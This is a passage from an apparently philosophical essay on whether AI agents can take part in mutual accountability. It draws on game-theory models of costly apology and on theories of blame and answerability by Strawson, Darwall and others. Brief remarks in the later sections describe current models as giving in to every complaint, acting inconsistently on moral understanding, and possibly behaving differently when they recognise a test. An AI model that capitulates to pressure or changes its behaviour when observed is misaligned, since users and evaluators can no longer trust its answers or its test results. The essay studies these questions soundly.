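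In round 4 she retaliates for the mistake, in round 5 he retaliates for the retaliation, and so on, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. If the one whose turn it is to cooperate then defects by mistake, both will defect and get 1 point a round until one of them cooperates by mistake. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all moves at random, average cooperation in the tournament fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat no longer won.

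She can end the feud by forgiving the mistake and cooperating in round 4. They then both return to 3 points a round, and she loses 3 points in all. If she retaliates, she wins 5 points in round 4, but during the feud she averages half a point a round less than if they both cooperated. Forgiving leaves her better off if they have at least seven rounds to play, counting the one with the mistake.

She can't forgive everything, though. Suppose she forgives each defection with probability *q*, and otherwise retaliates in the next round. A partner who knows this could defect every other round. When he defects, he gets 5, because she has just seen him cooperate. When he cooperates, he gets 3 if she has forgiven him and 0 if she hasn't, an average of 3*q*. So he averages (5 + 3*q*)/2 points a round, which is more than the 3 points he would get by always cooperating if *q* is above one third. When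 Knight and colleagues added the entries from a more recent tournament, a generous version of tit for tat that forgives a third of the time finished one place ahead of the original.

He can also end the feud himself. A player using contrite tit for tat who has defected without a good reason accepts the retaliation without answering it, which is a kind of wordless apology. The colleague would cooperate in round 5 despite her defection in round 4, giving her no reason to defect again. Each of them would lose 1 point overall. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity works very well among players who haven't adapted to mistakes, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players who have.

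Contrition works only if both players agree about what happened. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) reports that contrite players recover from wrong moves much better than tit-for-tat players, but are vulnerable to errors of perception. If the woman thinks her colleague defected while he thinks he cooperated, her retaliation will look to him like an unprovoked attack. Silent contrition can't settle this disagreement, but two people would normally talk about it, and an excuse or explanation could clear it up.

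### Why an apology has to cost something

Suppose the woman forgives everyone who apologises, and permanently stops cooperating with anyone who defects without apologising. If apologisers lose no points, the best way to play against her is to defect and apologise in every round. This earns 5 points a round, while cooperating earns 3. If apologisers lose *k* points each time, defecting and apologising earns 5 − *k*, so cooperating earns more only if *k* is greater than 2.

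So the apology has to take more than 2 points from the player who makes it, because a player gains exactly 2 points in one round by defecting on a cooperator. Playing some rounds honestly doesn't help the cheat, who still earns less than 3 points in every dishonest round.

If a player loses 2.5 points for each apology, an honest player who defects by accident once in a hundred rounds loses an average of 0.025 points a round by apologising. A cheat who apologises every round loses 2.5 points a round. Apologies can therefore separate honest players from cheats even if the deduction is the same for both, because cheats need to apologise much more often.

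An apology can also require too great a sacrifice. If the colleague doesn't apologise, they will both get 1 point a round from then on instead of 3, so apologising is worth it for him only if he loses less than 2 points for each remaining round. With ten rounds left, he should be willing to give up as many as 20 points. With one round left, any loss large enough to deter a cheat would be too large for an honest player to accept.

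If an apology takes between 2 and 4 points from the cheater, cheating is worse than cooperating honestly but still better than being shut out, which brings only 1 point a round. Someone who will never cooperate would therefore keep cheating and apologising. How much the woman minds depends on where the points go. If he loses them only because apologising is unpleasant, she gets nothing in the rounds when he cheats. If he gives them to her, 3 points make up her loss completely.

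By this standard, the AI agent's apology for the missed reminder was worthless, because the agent gave up nothing to make it and could have produced many more. But requiring agents to give something up when they apologize may not be enough, since *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that such apologies between language-model agents did not necessarily lead to successful cooperation.

### Letting apologies evolve

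This calculation assumed a partner who forgives every apology. *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) examines whether such partners would survive in a population of 100 players who meet in pairs, usually for about ten rounds. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the other player gains 2. Before they start, a player can give up a quarter of a point to propose that both cooperate throughout, and the other can accept or refuse. Players sometimes make the wrong move by accident. Whoever breaks an agreement owes the other 4 points in compensation, and the agreement ends. Players tend to copy others who have more points, so successful strategies spread.

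Without apologies, the most successful players proposed agreements, kept them, and took revenge by defecting for the rest of the game once an agreement was broken. This worked better than walking away and led to more cooperation than in populations without agreements, so compensation and revenge can produce quite a lot of cooperation without apology.

The researchers then let a player who had defected save the agreement by immediately paying the victim. When this payment was between the 1-point cost of cooperating and the 4 points of compensation, the most successful players cooperated, apologised for their accidents and forgave others who apologised. Cooperation rose well above its level under revenge alone, even when one move in ten went wrong. When the payment was under 1 point, cheats who defected and apologised every time took over, and there was less cooperation than with revenge alone.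 With one move in ten going wrong, revenge became the better choice again once the payment reached about 7 points.

The 1-point threshold corresponds to the 2-point threshold in Axelrod's game, because in both cases a player has to give up more points to apologize than a player gains in one round by defecting on a cooperator. When players could set the size of the apologies they made and expected, expecting a bigger apology than one was prepared to make was always a bad strategy.

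Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call an apology sincere if the compensation is large enough, and they assume that whoever breaks an agreement will hand it over. In real life, somebody would have to enforce that. Nobody in their model feels sorry or complains, and players forgive if and only if the other side compensates them. Agreements matter a lot for the model's results. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a review of this line of research, says that apologies are uncommon between players who have made no commitment to each other. Similarly, three-year-olds apologised for leaving only if they had agreed to play.

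In *When It’s Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O’Connor (2018) come closer to modelling guilt. Players in their game score 3, 2, 1 or 0 points each round. In the main simulations, a match lasts 20 rounds on average and one move in a hundred goes wrong. Some players always cooperate and others always defect. Grim triggers cooperate until their partner defects once, then defect for the rest of the match. Guilt-prone players do the same, except that they apologise for their own defections and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers always defect and always apologise, but their partners don’t always believe them.

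By the earlier reasoning, if partners believed every apology, apologizing would have to cost more than 1 point in this game to deter fakers. A much lower cost is enough if partners sometimes see through a fake, because a faker who is caught loses the partner's cooperation for the rest of the match. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations from different starting populations to see how often the guilt-prone players took over. These players had their best chance with an apology cost of 0.4 points if fakers succeeded 95% of the time, and 0.2 points if fakers succeeded 90% of the time. When faking was harder still, any cost lowered their chances.

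This suggests that guilt might be useful because, if people can recognise real guilt to some extent, they can accept apologies that demand less of the person apologising. Rosenstock and O'Connor note that people can recognise guilt only imperfectly, since, unlike some other emotions, it has no standard facial expression.

Guilt doesn't always evolve in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model. A population in which everyone always defects will stay that way, because a few guilt-prone newcomers can't spread. The guilt-prone strategy also combines apologising with forgiving people who apologise, and the model doesn't explain how the two came to go together. The model's players don't have feelings, but Rosenstock and O'Connor reason that guilt causes this sort of behaviour in humans, so guilt would have been useful wherever the behaviour was.

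### What has to be in place

The models differ in many details, but apology needs much the same conditions in all of them:

- The parties have to deal with each other repeatedly. Without future rounds, nobody has a reason to pay for forgiveness.
- The victim has to be able to tell who the offender is and recognise them next time. A cheat who can come back under a new name doesn't need to apologise at all.
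- The offender has to feel the cost. In a model, this only means that the cost makes the offender's way of playing less likely to spread. If someone else pays for the apology and this changes nothing about how the offender acts, cheating is free again.
- The victim has to be able to leave, or at least to stop cooperating, which in the model by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues actually worked better than leaving. If she can do neither, the offender loses nothing by ignoring her.

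Protest is missing from this list because neither model includes it. A player can retaliate, but can't first tell the other player what was wrong and wait to see how they respond. The models therefore support the idea that apology can rescue a partnership, but they don't test Tomasello's more specific proposal that protest evolved to give offenders a chance to reform.

Tomasello doubts that tit for tat can explain obligation. A favour may make someone grateful and willing to return it, but he thinks the giver has a claim to something in return only if both people see themselves as part of a "we" that regulates what they do. He adds that young children who fail to return a favour typically don't apologise or make excuses. If he is right, the models may explain why apologising is beneficial without explaining why people think they owe anyone an apology.

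### Does cooperation depend on blame?

Premise (1) was that human moral cooperation depends on mutual accountability, but cooperation in general clearly doesn't. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish, and can cheat by biting the client instead. Baumard and colleagues cite work by Bshary and Grutter which found that clients make cleaners cooperate by punishing them and switching partners, presumably without any apology from the cleaners. People also manage without blame in some of their dealings. A shopper who buys mouldy bread can switch to another bakery without saying a word, and bakers who lose customers this way have a good reason to sell fresher bread. Two firms that don't trust each other can sign a contract with a penalty clause, and whichever breaks it will have to pay, whether or not it apologises.

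A defender of premise (1) could reply that none of this is *moral* cooperation. That may be true of the fish, and perhaps of the shopper. But if cooperation counts as moral only when the parties hold each other to account, premise (1) is true by definition, and premise (4) becomes much harder to defend. Premise (4) says that an aligned AI system must be able to take part in moral cooperation. If the kind of cooperation between shoppers and bakers would keep people safe and well served, it is unclear why an AI system would also need to be capable of the moral kind.

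A better reply is that markets and contracts work only because people hold one another to account in the background. For example, judges have to explain their rulings, and food inspectors who take bribes risk punishment. This seems right, since no contract covers everything and somebody has to decide the cases it leaves out. But it means only that some people in the system must be accountable to others, not that every pair of parties who cooperate must be accountable to each other.

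The evolutionary evidence doesn't settle whether blame and apology are necessary, because a practice can make cooperation possible without being the only thing that could. Rosenstock and O'Connor illustrate this with giraffes, which evolved long necks to reach trees, though they didn't have to evolve them to eat. But a giraffe with a long neck may well depend on it now. Human friendships and families may likewise depend on blame and apology, even if people could have evolved to cooperate without them.

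The models support premise (1) most strongly where people often make mistakes, can't easily replace one another and have no contract to rely on. These conditions fit a marriage or a small band of foragers fairly well, and roughly fit two colleagues who share an office. They fit the woman and her reminder agent much less well, because she can easily switch to a different agent.

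## Blame, and what it takes to be answerable

The woman could switch to another reminder agent, but she may first want to tell the old one off. Whether that makes any more sense than shouting at an alarm clock depends on what blame is and what it takes to answer it. Two premises depend on this too: premise (2), that mutual accountability requires parties whom others can blame and who can answer, and premise (3), that AI systems cannot be such parties.

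### Participants and problems

In his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson pointed out how much people mind whether others act towards them with goodwill, malice or indifference. The woman resents it if her colleague forgets her reminder and is grateful if he remembers. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes, and counted guilt and forgiveness among them. Someone open to having these attitudes towards another person takes what he called the participant attitude, and sees the other person as involved in a relationship with them. In *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, Beglin (2024) points out that gratitude for someone's help differs from pleasure at a good weather forecast.

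People can also take an objective attitude, and see someone as a problem to manage or treat. A nurse insulted by a delirious patient will probably think about the patient's medication, and won't wait for an apology. This attitude need not be cold. Beglin gives the example of parents, who are very close to their baby but relate to it mainly as someone to look after and bring up. If they hear that their small child has hurt another child at daycare, they may worry about how they are raising her without resenting what she did.

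Strawson distinguished excuses from exemptions. Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, give the example of someone who knocks into you because somebody else pushed them down the stairs. This person has an excuse because the collision showed no ill will, but you could still resent it if they knocked you over on purpose tomorrow. Small children, animals and tables are exempt. Resentment is out of place whatever they do, because they lack the abilities it presupposes. If a calendar service broke down on Thursday morning, that might excuse the woman's agent. But if premise (3) is true, the agent is exempt and never needed an excuse.

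### Getting someone off your foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, describes two ways of giving a man who is standing on your foot a reason to move. You could get him to see that you are in pain, perhaps just by wincing. If he sympathises, he has a reason to move, but anyone else who could relieve your pain would have the same reason to do so. Or you could tell him to get off. If he accepts that you are entitled to demand this, he has a reason that comes from your authority, and he owes you some kind of answer if he stays.

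Darwall also imagines someone who scrupulously avoids stepping on other people's feet, and thinks nothing matters more, but who denies that anybody has the authority to demand this of him. He would be very unlikely to step on your foot, but if he did, complaining to him would be useless, because he doesn't think he answers to you or to anyone else. An AI system that followed all its rules might likewise not think it answers to anyone.

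You assume more about someone when you blame them than when you advise them. You can advise a man to take his pills without supposing that he could see why he should. But if you blame him for ignoring a demand, Darwall argues, you have to suppose that he could recognise the demand as legitimate and hold himself to it. This applies even to a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups. If she thought he couldn't accept her authority, she could only threaten him, and the threat would give him no reason to do the push-ups if he could escape the punishment.

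Darwall calls what the sergeant has to assume second-personal competence, which is the ability to make demands of others, recognise their demands as legitimate, and hold oneself to them. He thinks it is necessary and sufficient for having moral obligations. It is necessary because nobody can have a moral obligation without being accountable to someone, and nobody can be accountable without being able to hold themselves to account. It is sufficient because anyone capable of mutual accountability shares the basic authority to make demands, and others can make demands of them in return. Being human isn't a further requirement, so if an AI system had this competence, it would have obligations to people, and they would have obligations to it.

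### Three things that blame can be

At its thinnest, blame is a judgment that something was at fault, as when an investigator blames a worn tyre for a crash. It requires only a standard that the thing failed to meet. Keshet calls this thin normativity in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), and observes that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is malfunctioning but isn't mistaken. The woman can blame her agent in this sense.

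She may also be angry with it. People get angry with all sorts of things, but resentment involves thinking that somebody showed too little regard for you. Smith and Vickers say that someone who bangs their knee on a coffee table may be irritated, but is confused if they sincerely blame the table. So the strength of the woman's feelings doesn't show whether they are appropriate to their target.

Blame can also be a demand that calls for a reply, as Darwall understands it. One difficulty is that people blame the dead, and often resent the living without telling them. Darwall's view can allow for this if such blame is an unsent message that its target could have understood and answered. Premise (2) is about parties who can answer, so the demand matters most for it. A judgment of fault doesn't need an answer, and a feeling may not either.

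### Infants, psychopaths and companies

Philosophers have proposed various conditions for being answerable. The table shows how three familiar cases do on six of them.

| Condition | Infants | Psychopaths | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the demand | No | Yes, at least as a rule that others enforce | Yes, through its staff and procedures |
| Accepts it as legitimate | No | Doubtful | Yes, by admitting fault or adopting a policy |
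| Changes in response to reasons | No, though rewards can change what they do | Mainly when it suits them | Yes, if its decision-making works |
| Feels guilt | No | Little or none | Only through its members |
| Lasts as the same party | Yes | Yes | Yes, often for longer than its staff |
| Has something to lose | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as money and reputation |

Infants persist over time and have a lot to lose, but nobody can sensibly demand an explanation from them. So those two conditions aren't enough to make someone answerable, even if they turn out to be necessary.

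Psychopaths are more controversial. Smith and Vickers think they are exempt because they lack empathy, however well they imitate people who have it. They say we might be angry with a psychopath and would probably support punishment, but we take the objective attitude once we know what he is like. Beglin mentions Gary Watson's related argument that many adults with psychopathy can't recognise other people as rightly making claims on them. But Beglin also describes Pamela Hieronymi's view that resentment is a protest against treatment that threatens one's standing as a moral equal. She suggests that an adult with psychopathy can pose that threat in a way a child can't, because society takes what adults do more seriously.

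These views are compatible if they are about different things. You can protest against what a psychopath did, partly so that everyone else knows it was wrong, without expecting him to see your point. This may also best describe what people are doing when they post furious complaints about a chatbot. Such protest is sensible, but it doesn't make the chatbot answerable.

Companies are the most useful comparison for AI. Many people blame BP, not just its executives, for its oil spill. Smith and Vickers draw on the work of Deborah Tollefsen, who argues that companies can respond to moral criticism because they gather information, deliberate and decide as groups. Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, imagines writing on a company's Facebook page that it owes him an apology. He might appreciate apologies from individual employees, but they wouldn't really satisfy the demand.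 The company itself would have to respond through its decision-making procedure.

Companies have no feelings of their own, but perhaps they can answer for what they do only because their staff have a conscience. If so, the example of companies doesn't show that guilt is unnecessary. Margaret Gilbert argues that someone can feel remorse as a member of a group for something the group did, even if they had no part in it. On Knudsen's own account, second-personal competence requires sympathy, the ability to act on it, and attitudes towards oneself, such as guilt.

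Imagine a company whose employees don't care about its customers at all, but whose procedures reliably identify justified complaints, explain what went wrong, pay compensation and prevent the same thing from happening again. Customers might find it a bit chilling, but they could hold it to account better than they can most companies. So guilt doesn't seem necessary for answering a demand, although it may be necessary for other things people want from someone who has wronged them.

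### How current AI systems do

A current language model can usually summarise the woman's complaint, work out whether the facts support it and suggest how to put things right. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) say that leading models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate exam and can identify what matters morally in unfamiliar cases. They cite a study by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning was rated as good as humans' or better when the morally important features of a case were made clear, but worse when they weren't. If understanding a demand is a practical ability, current systems have a good deal of it.

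It is harder to tell whether a system accepts a demand as legitimate. An agent's written statement that the woman is right to complain is weak evidence, because the chatbot that apologised for recommending a giraffe as chief executive also agreed with the complaint against it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest testing what a system does when following a norm becomes inconvenient. For example, researchers could put it in the majority in one vote and the minority in another, and see whether it supports the same rules both times. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think such experiments could tell us more about an AI system's commitments than we can know about a person's, although a system might recognise the test and behave differently.

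A system could pass this test and still be like the man who never steps on anybody's foot but answers to no one. A better test would also vary who makes the demand. An agent that cancels the reminder when the woman tells it to, but ignores the same message from a stranger, is at least keeping track of who has standing. Software permissions can do this too, so it would be more impressive if the agent could also handle unfamiliar cases, such as a message from the woman's husband saying she has changed her mind.

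Agents often change course within a conversation when someone points out a mistake. But answering blame sometimes means rejecting it. If the woman blamed her colleague for losing a letter he had never seen, he would tell her he hadn't seen it, and he would probably keep saying so if she raised her voice. An agent that gives in to every complaint is responding to pressure, not to reasons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe current models more generally as "deeply inconstant". In their view, the models understand morality well but don't reliably act on that understanding.

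Nobody has established that any AI system feels guilt. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite Sofroniew and colleagues, who argue that language models may have "functional emotions", which are internal representations of emotion concepts that affect what the models do. Having such representations is different from feeling anything. Darwall describes guilt as the feeling that others rightly blame you, and says that people naturally express it by admitting fault, apologising and making amends. A system could be reliably disposed to do all of this without the feeling. If guilt isn't needed, it matters less whether that disposition would be guilt or only a good substitute.

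Current agents also have very little to lose. The woman paid the $60, not her agent. An operator could delete the agent as punishment, then restore it from a copy five minutes later. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar suggest that future systems might have long-term goals and need money and computing power to pursue them, so others could set them back by taking these away. But it isn't obvious that being answerable requires having something to lose. Someone who owned nothing and feared nothing could still see that they had wronged you and try to put it right. In the evolutionary models, apologisers had to give something up because otherwise cheats would take over. That is a reason not to believe an agent with nothing at stake, but not a reason to think it can't be answerable.

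### Which AI would the woman be blaming?

It is usually easy to say whether the person who apologises is the person who broke the promise. With an AI agent, there are at least four candidates for what the woman might blame:

- The weights are the numbers that a model's training produces, and huge numbers of conversations use the same ones. If the model is generally bad at following up, the fault may lie in them. But the same weights may have got thousands of other people to renew their permits on time.
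- The running copy that handled Monday's conversation wrote "I will remind you". It had probably stopped running long before Thursday, and the copy that wrote the apology had never dealt with her before.
- The persona is the character that she seems to be talking to, with its own name and manner. It can survive a change of weights, as a role in a play survives a change of actor. But her neighbour's agent may have exactly the same persona without having forgotten anything.
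- The deployed product includes the model, its instructions, its tools, its memory and the service that runs them. The product failed to deliver the reminder, possibly because of a broken scheduler that has nothing to do with the model. It can also keep records and issue refunds, but mostly because a company is behind it.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that something which exists for only a few minutes could be a person, so they consider only systems in which software added to the model supplies memory, stable dispositions and continuing commitments. For the woman, this would be a long-running agent with its own record of what it has undertaken for her. As a target of blame, it would be narrower than the whole product and would last longer than the copy that ran on Monday.

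Copying makes this harder. Suppose the operator duplicates her agent on Tuesday, memory included. Do both agents now owe her a reminder, or is it enough for one of them to send it? Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that systems able to split and merge raise deep puzzles about how many persons there are. Accountability, though, may require only a rule about who inherits an obligation. When a company splits in two, laws and contracts settle who has to honour its warranties, and nobody needs a theory of identity.

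Memory between sessions makes a big practical difference. Without it, the woman has to persuade her agent that the missed reminder happened, and the agent can't tell whether she is making it up. With it, she can bring up the fine next month, and the agent can check what it said. But remembering a promise doesn't make someone the person who made it. If a new employee reads his predecessor's diary, he can take over her appointments, but he isn't to blame for the ones she missed. Memory therefore seems better at passing on obligations than blame.

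Who controls the agent's memory also matters. If the operator restores the agent to Sunday's backup, the promise disappears from its records. An agent shouldn't be able to escape a promise because its records were erased, just as a company can't escape a debt by deleting its emails. So something outside the agent, such as a log the user can see, has to help settle what it has promised.

Retraining changes the agent's dispositions as well as its records. If the developers read the woman's complaint and retrain the model until it follows up on reminders, the developers, rather than the model, have responded to her reasons. They have taken the objective attitude to the model and treated the fault, as a doctor might. This needn't rule out accountability, since a forgetful person can take medication and still answer for what they forget. But that person has usually seen the problem and agreed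 to the treatment. Retraining could also keep an agent's name and memory while replacing most of its dispositions. If the agent said "It won't happen again" before such retraining, one version would be making a promise about what another version will do.

### Two arguments that AI systems can't be responsible

Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can commit itself to something. Lying expresses a commitment to a course of action, though a bad one, while the movements of an epileptic seizure don't. To commit itself, an agent must have thoughts that are about something from its own point of view, and be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet thinks these abilities make up the kind of free will that responsibility requires, and that language models can't be responsible because they lack both.

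Keshet says that models lack these because their words are about things only through people's interpretation, just as a thermometer's reading is about the temperature. A model calculates probabilities for what comes next and picks partly at random. The same prompt can produce different outputs, but this randomness isn't choice. Models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one are doing more of the same, because they select by likelihood, consistency or an external score, not by recognising one reason as better than another.

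Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice. If the woman's colleague decided whether to remind her by tossing a coin, that wouldn't make him any freer. But the case that AI systems could be responsible doesn't have to rest on randomness. Keshet also describes models as learning to predict human text, with no sampling during training. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which Howells-Whitaker and Lazar list among the methods for training current models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own outputs, and training makes the ones that get good results more likely. So models are not only copying patterns in what people wrote, though this doesn't prove that they have commitments.

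The larger problem is that Keshet infers what a system can't do from how it works. A description of a human brain in terms of cells firing wouldn't mention commitments or reasons either. Keshet needs to show that the statistical description rules them out, and the thermometer comparison doesn't show this, because a thermometer can't discuss the temperature, notice that it made a mistake or arrange to check again tomorrow. Even if Keshet's conclusion is correct, it applies only to AI systems that are trained on next-word prediction and generate text by sampling.

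Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, bases a very different argument on how people hold each other to what they say, rather than on what happens inside a model. People who talk to each other keep track of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. They can challenge each other, and those who prove unreliable lose credibility. Fenoglio argues that when people talk to language models, only the people do any of this. They decide whether an output is correct, what to make of it and who answers for the consequences. Having a commitment means having a place in this practice. Being good at chess doesn't make someone the referee, and similarly no amount of ability can give a system that place.

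This explains why companies can answer for things although they have no feelings. Legal and social practices have given them a position, with ways to complain to them and penalise them. It also explains why more capable models don't automatically become more accountable. But the position means nothing unless its holder has certain abilities. If a town passed a law making its benches responsible for injuries, the benches still couldn't respond to complaints. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position, so the argument supports the claim that they don't yet have it much better than the claim that they can't.

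### Three accounts on which some AI system could be responsible

Smith and Vickers start from Strawson's account of human responsibility because any AI system that becomes responsible will join an existing moral community. For a system to be responsible, people must be disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes, and it must really have the abilities that members of the community ordinarily have. These include having reactive attitudes, seeing other people's as demands, and responding to them. They think this takes emotions, so a "strong" AI system, with an inner life and the right emotions, could be responsible, while a "weak" one, which behaves like a person but has no inner life, is exempt.

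They consider the objection that exempt systems might become so common that their abilities count as ordinary. They reply that if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, it still wouldn't be right to blame a three-year-old for murder. They also admit that nobody can look inside an AI system to see whether it is strong, but point out that the same is true of our neighbours.

Their account seems right about three-year-olds, but companies are a problem for it. Smith and Vickers accept that some groups can be responsible, and the case for this rests on how groups deliberate and respond to criticism. If that is enough for a company, it is unclear why an AI system would also need feelings. Smith and Vickers wrote in 2021 that AI systems couldn't respond to moral criticism because they couldn't appreciate moral considerations or deliberate about them. Five years later, Howells-Whitaker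 and Lazar see strong evidence that models can analyse moral questions, but find them weaker at acting on the analysis.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks for a condition that researchers can test without finding out what a system believes or feels. In his view, an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. A person can break a norm and still be committed to it if they are prepared to accept criticism and do better. Conforming to a norm isn't enough to count as commitment. A working thermostat conforms but isn't committed, so when it stops working it needs to be repaired rather than condemned.

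He proposes that a system is committed to a goal if it keeps pursuing the goal as well as its resources allow, and changes how it thinks when those resources change. He calls this ability meta-reflection. Suppose the woman's agent suddenly loses much of its working memory. If it starts writing its promises down and checking the list, that is some evidence of a commitment to keeping them. If it carries on as before and forgets half of them, the commitment is weaker. Researchers could keep removing resources to see when the agent gives up. They would then have to decide which limitations excuse a failure and which show that the system was never competent.

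This has the advantage of giving engineers something they can measure, but it may measure determination better than accountability. A careful burglar also adapts when he has less time or light. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that the burglar is committed to the wrong norm, and that someone who keeps promises only to protect his reputation will stop when nobody is watching. Even so, the man who never steps on anyone's foot could pass every test of commitment to his rule while rejecting every complaint. The norm would have to be something like "answer justified complaints from the people you owe something to", not just "send the reminder".

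Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go furthest in separating responsibility from feeling. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that a person has two moral powers: the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from commitment to them, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what is worth doing in life. They argue that neither requires conscious experience. An artist can devote herself to her work without caring whether it makes her happy, and acting from commitment to a principle mainly means sticking to it when it is no longer convenient. They add that nobody can be certain of their own deepest motives, so it would be unfair to demand certainty about an AI system's.

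Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mainly ask who counts as a person in a just society, which is a different question from who can answer a complaint. Companies can answer complaints, but few people would give them a vote. An AI system might therefore become answerable well before it became a person in this sense. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think current systems are persons, and they expect that a future system would become one only if someone deliberately designed it to.

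### Raising a child and training a model

When a two-year-old hits her brother, her parents will probably tell her that this was unkind and that she should say sorry, though they know she only half understands. They treat her as slightly more answerable than she is, and over the years this helps her become answerable. Could people do the same with AI systems?

Some of Strawson's readers would be sympathetic to the idea. McGeer (2014) interprets his defence of holding people responsible as consequentialist, which suggests that the effects of the practice help to justify it. Darwall, who also draws on Strawson, thinks good effects are the wrong kind of reason for blame, because the fact that blaming someone would improve them doesn't give anyone the authority to do it. The child's case could satisfy both views. Her parents may scold her now because it will help her learn, and by the time she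 is sixteen, her brother will have the right to complain.

Training resembles a child's upbringing in some ways. A model receives corrections before it can make sense of them, and they change its behaviour. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also point out that children don't choose the values they grow up with. If upbringing doesn't stop people from having a view of their own, training needn't stop an AI system from having one either, provided it can later revise what it learned.

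But training an AI differs from raising a child in important ways. A child learns partly by hearing complaints from the people she has hurt, whose feelings she cares about, and she remembers those people the next day. A training process adjusts a model's weights whether or not the model represents the correction as coming from someone who was wronged. Most of the training also happens before the woman meets her agent, so her complaint may not affect that agent at all. The child also soon makes complaints of her own, such as that her parents promised ice cream, and they have to answer her. An AI system that only received demands would be learning obedience, which is at most half of mutual accountability.

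Child-rearing also works because children have the potential to become answerable, which cats, for example, lack. The comparison therefore can't show that AI systems have this potential, but it shows that an ability missing at the start can develop through the practice that requires it. Developers could make the comparison closer by giving agents lasting records, letting them learn from users' justified complaints, and letting them reject unjustified ones. This would be an experiment worth watching, but developers shouldn't tell users that it has already succeeded.

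### "Does not yet" and "cannot"

Premise (2) is plausible if blaming someone means making a demand of them, and answering means recognising when the demand is justified, responding to the reasons behind it and staying around to put things right. A party that can do none of this can't take part in mutual accountability. If the premise also requires felt guilt, companies are evidence against it, because they can be answerable without feeling guilt themselves. A defender can still argue that companies rely on the feelings of the people inside them.

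Premise (3) is largely true of current AI systems. They understand complaints well, but they give in too easily, act on moral considerations unreliably, and often can't carry a commitment from one conversation to the next. Human institutions also give them no role in which to answer for what they do. All of this could change. Better engineering might make agents steadier and give them lasting records, and institutions could decide which agent inherits a promise when someone copies or replaces the agent that made it.

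The stronger claim, that AI systems *cannot* be answerable, requires an obstacle that such changes couldn't remove. The best candidate is a lack of feeling. If being answerable requires actually feeling guilt, and no AI system could ever feel anything, then (3) is permanently true. But companies are an apparent counterexample to the first premise, and nobody has established the second. For now, the evidence supports only the weaker version of (3), that AI systems can't yet do their part in the relationship.

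## What an apology does, and whether an AI system can make one

An AI system that can't yet answer for what it does can still write that it is sorry, as the woman's agent did. Whether this counts as an apology depends on what an apology has to do beyond saying sorry.

### What sets an apology apart

*On the moral permissibility of robot apologies* (Kureha, 2023) starts from the different things people say when someone challenges their behaviour. To apologise is to admit that you did it, that it was wrong and that you are responsible. Each alternative withholds one of these admissions. The colleague's excuse about the hospital doesn't admit responsibility, and his justification about the car doesn't admit that he did anything wrong. If he says "You must have asked somebody else", he is denying that he did it.

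An explanation can go with any of these. With "The message went to your old number", the woman learns what happened but not whether anyone was at fault. Sympathy doesn't involve fault, so a stranger at the bus stop could sincerely say "I'm sorry you got a fine". Public figures sometimes exploit the ambiguity of "sorry" to sound apologetic without admitting anything, as in "I'm sorry if I hurt your feelings".

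Chatbots also blur these distinctions. Magnus and colleagues describe a conversation in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer it gave the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was "really sorry to hear that", that it understood how frustrating this was, and that it wanted to help make things right. Magnus and colleagues treat this reply as an apology, but by Kureha's test it is closer to sympathy, because Copilot never admitted giving the wrong answer. That was arguably the better reply, since nothing in the conversation showed that Copilot had given one.

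### Nick Smith's categorical apology

The philosopher Nick Smith calls the fullest kind of apology a categorical apology. It accepts blame, expresses remorse and commits to reform and redress. Magnus and colleagues list its twelve features, and sorting them by what each mainly depends on gives this table:

| Feature | Mainly depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. States what happened | Words, which have to be true |
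| 2. Accepts responsibility | Words |
| 3. Comes from whoever is responsible | Standing |
| 4. Names the harms, without hiding a large one behind a small one | Words |
| 5. Names the moral principles that make them wrong | Words |
| 6. Shares those principles with the victim | Words, then later conduct |
| 7. Recognises the victim as a moral agent | Words |
| 8. Expresses regret without conditions | Words, with remorse behind them |
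| 9. Reaches the victim | Words |
| 10. Commits to reform and redress | Words, then later conduct |
| 11. Is sincere | Remorse |
| 12. Comes with sorrow, guilt and sympathy | Remorse |

The bank's recorded message has features 1 and 9 and perhaps one or two more. A language model can produce wording for most of the features. *Who's Sorry Now*, a 2025 study of chatbot apologies, observes that such apologies can look more like empathic or explanatory apologies than rote ones because nobody scripts them. Magnus and colleagues still think that Copilot's message is no better than the recording, because there is no feeling behind its sympathy.

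Counting how many features on Smith's list a chatbot can satisfy can't settle whether it can apologise, because Smith treats the list as an ideal and many genuine apologies fall short of it. For example, a colleague who mumbles "Sorry, my fault" and hands over $30 has apologised without naming any moral principles. Magnus and colleagues accept this, so they argue for their conclusion in another way.

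### Why chatbot apologies might all be rote

Their argument is that chatbots lack the linguistic and moral agency that a genuine apology takes.

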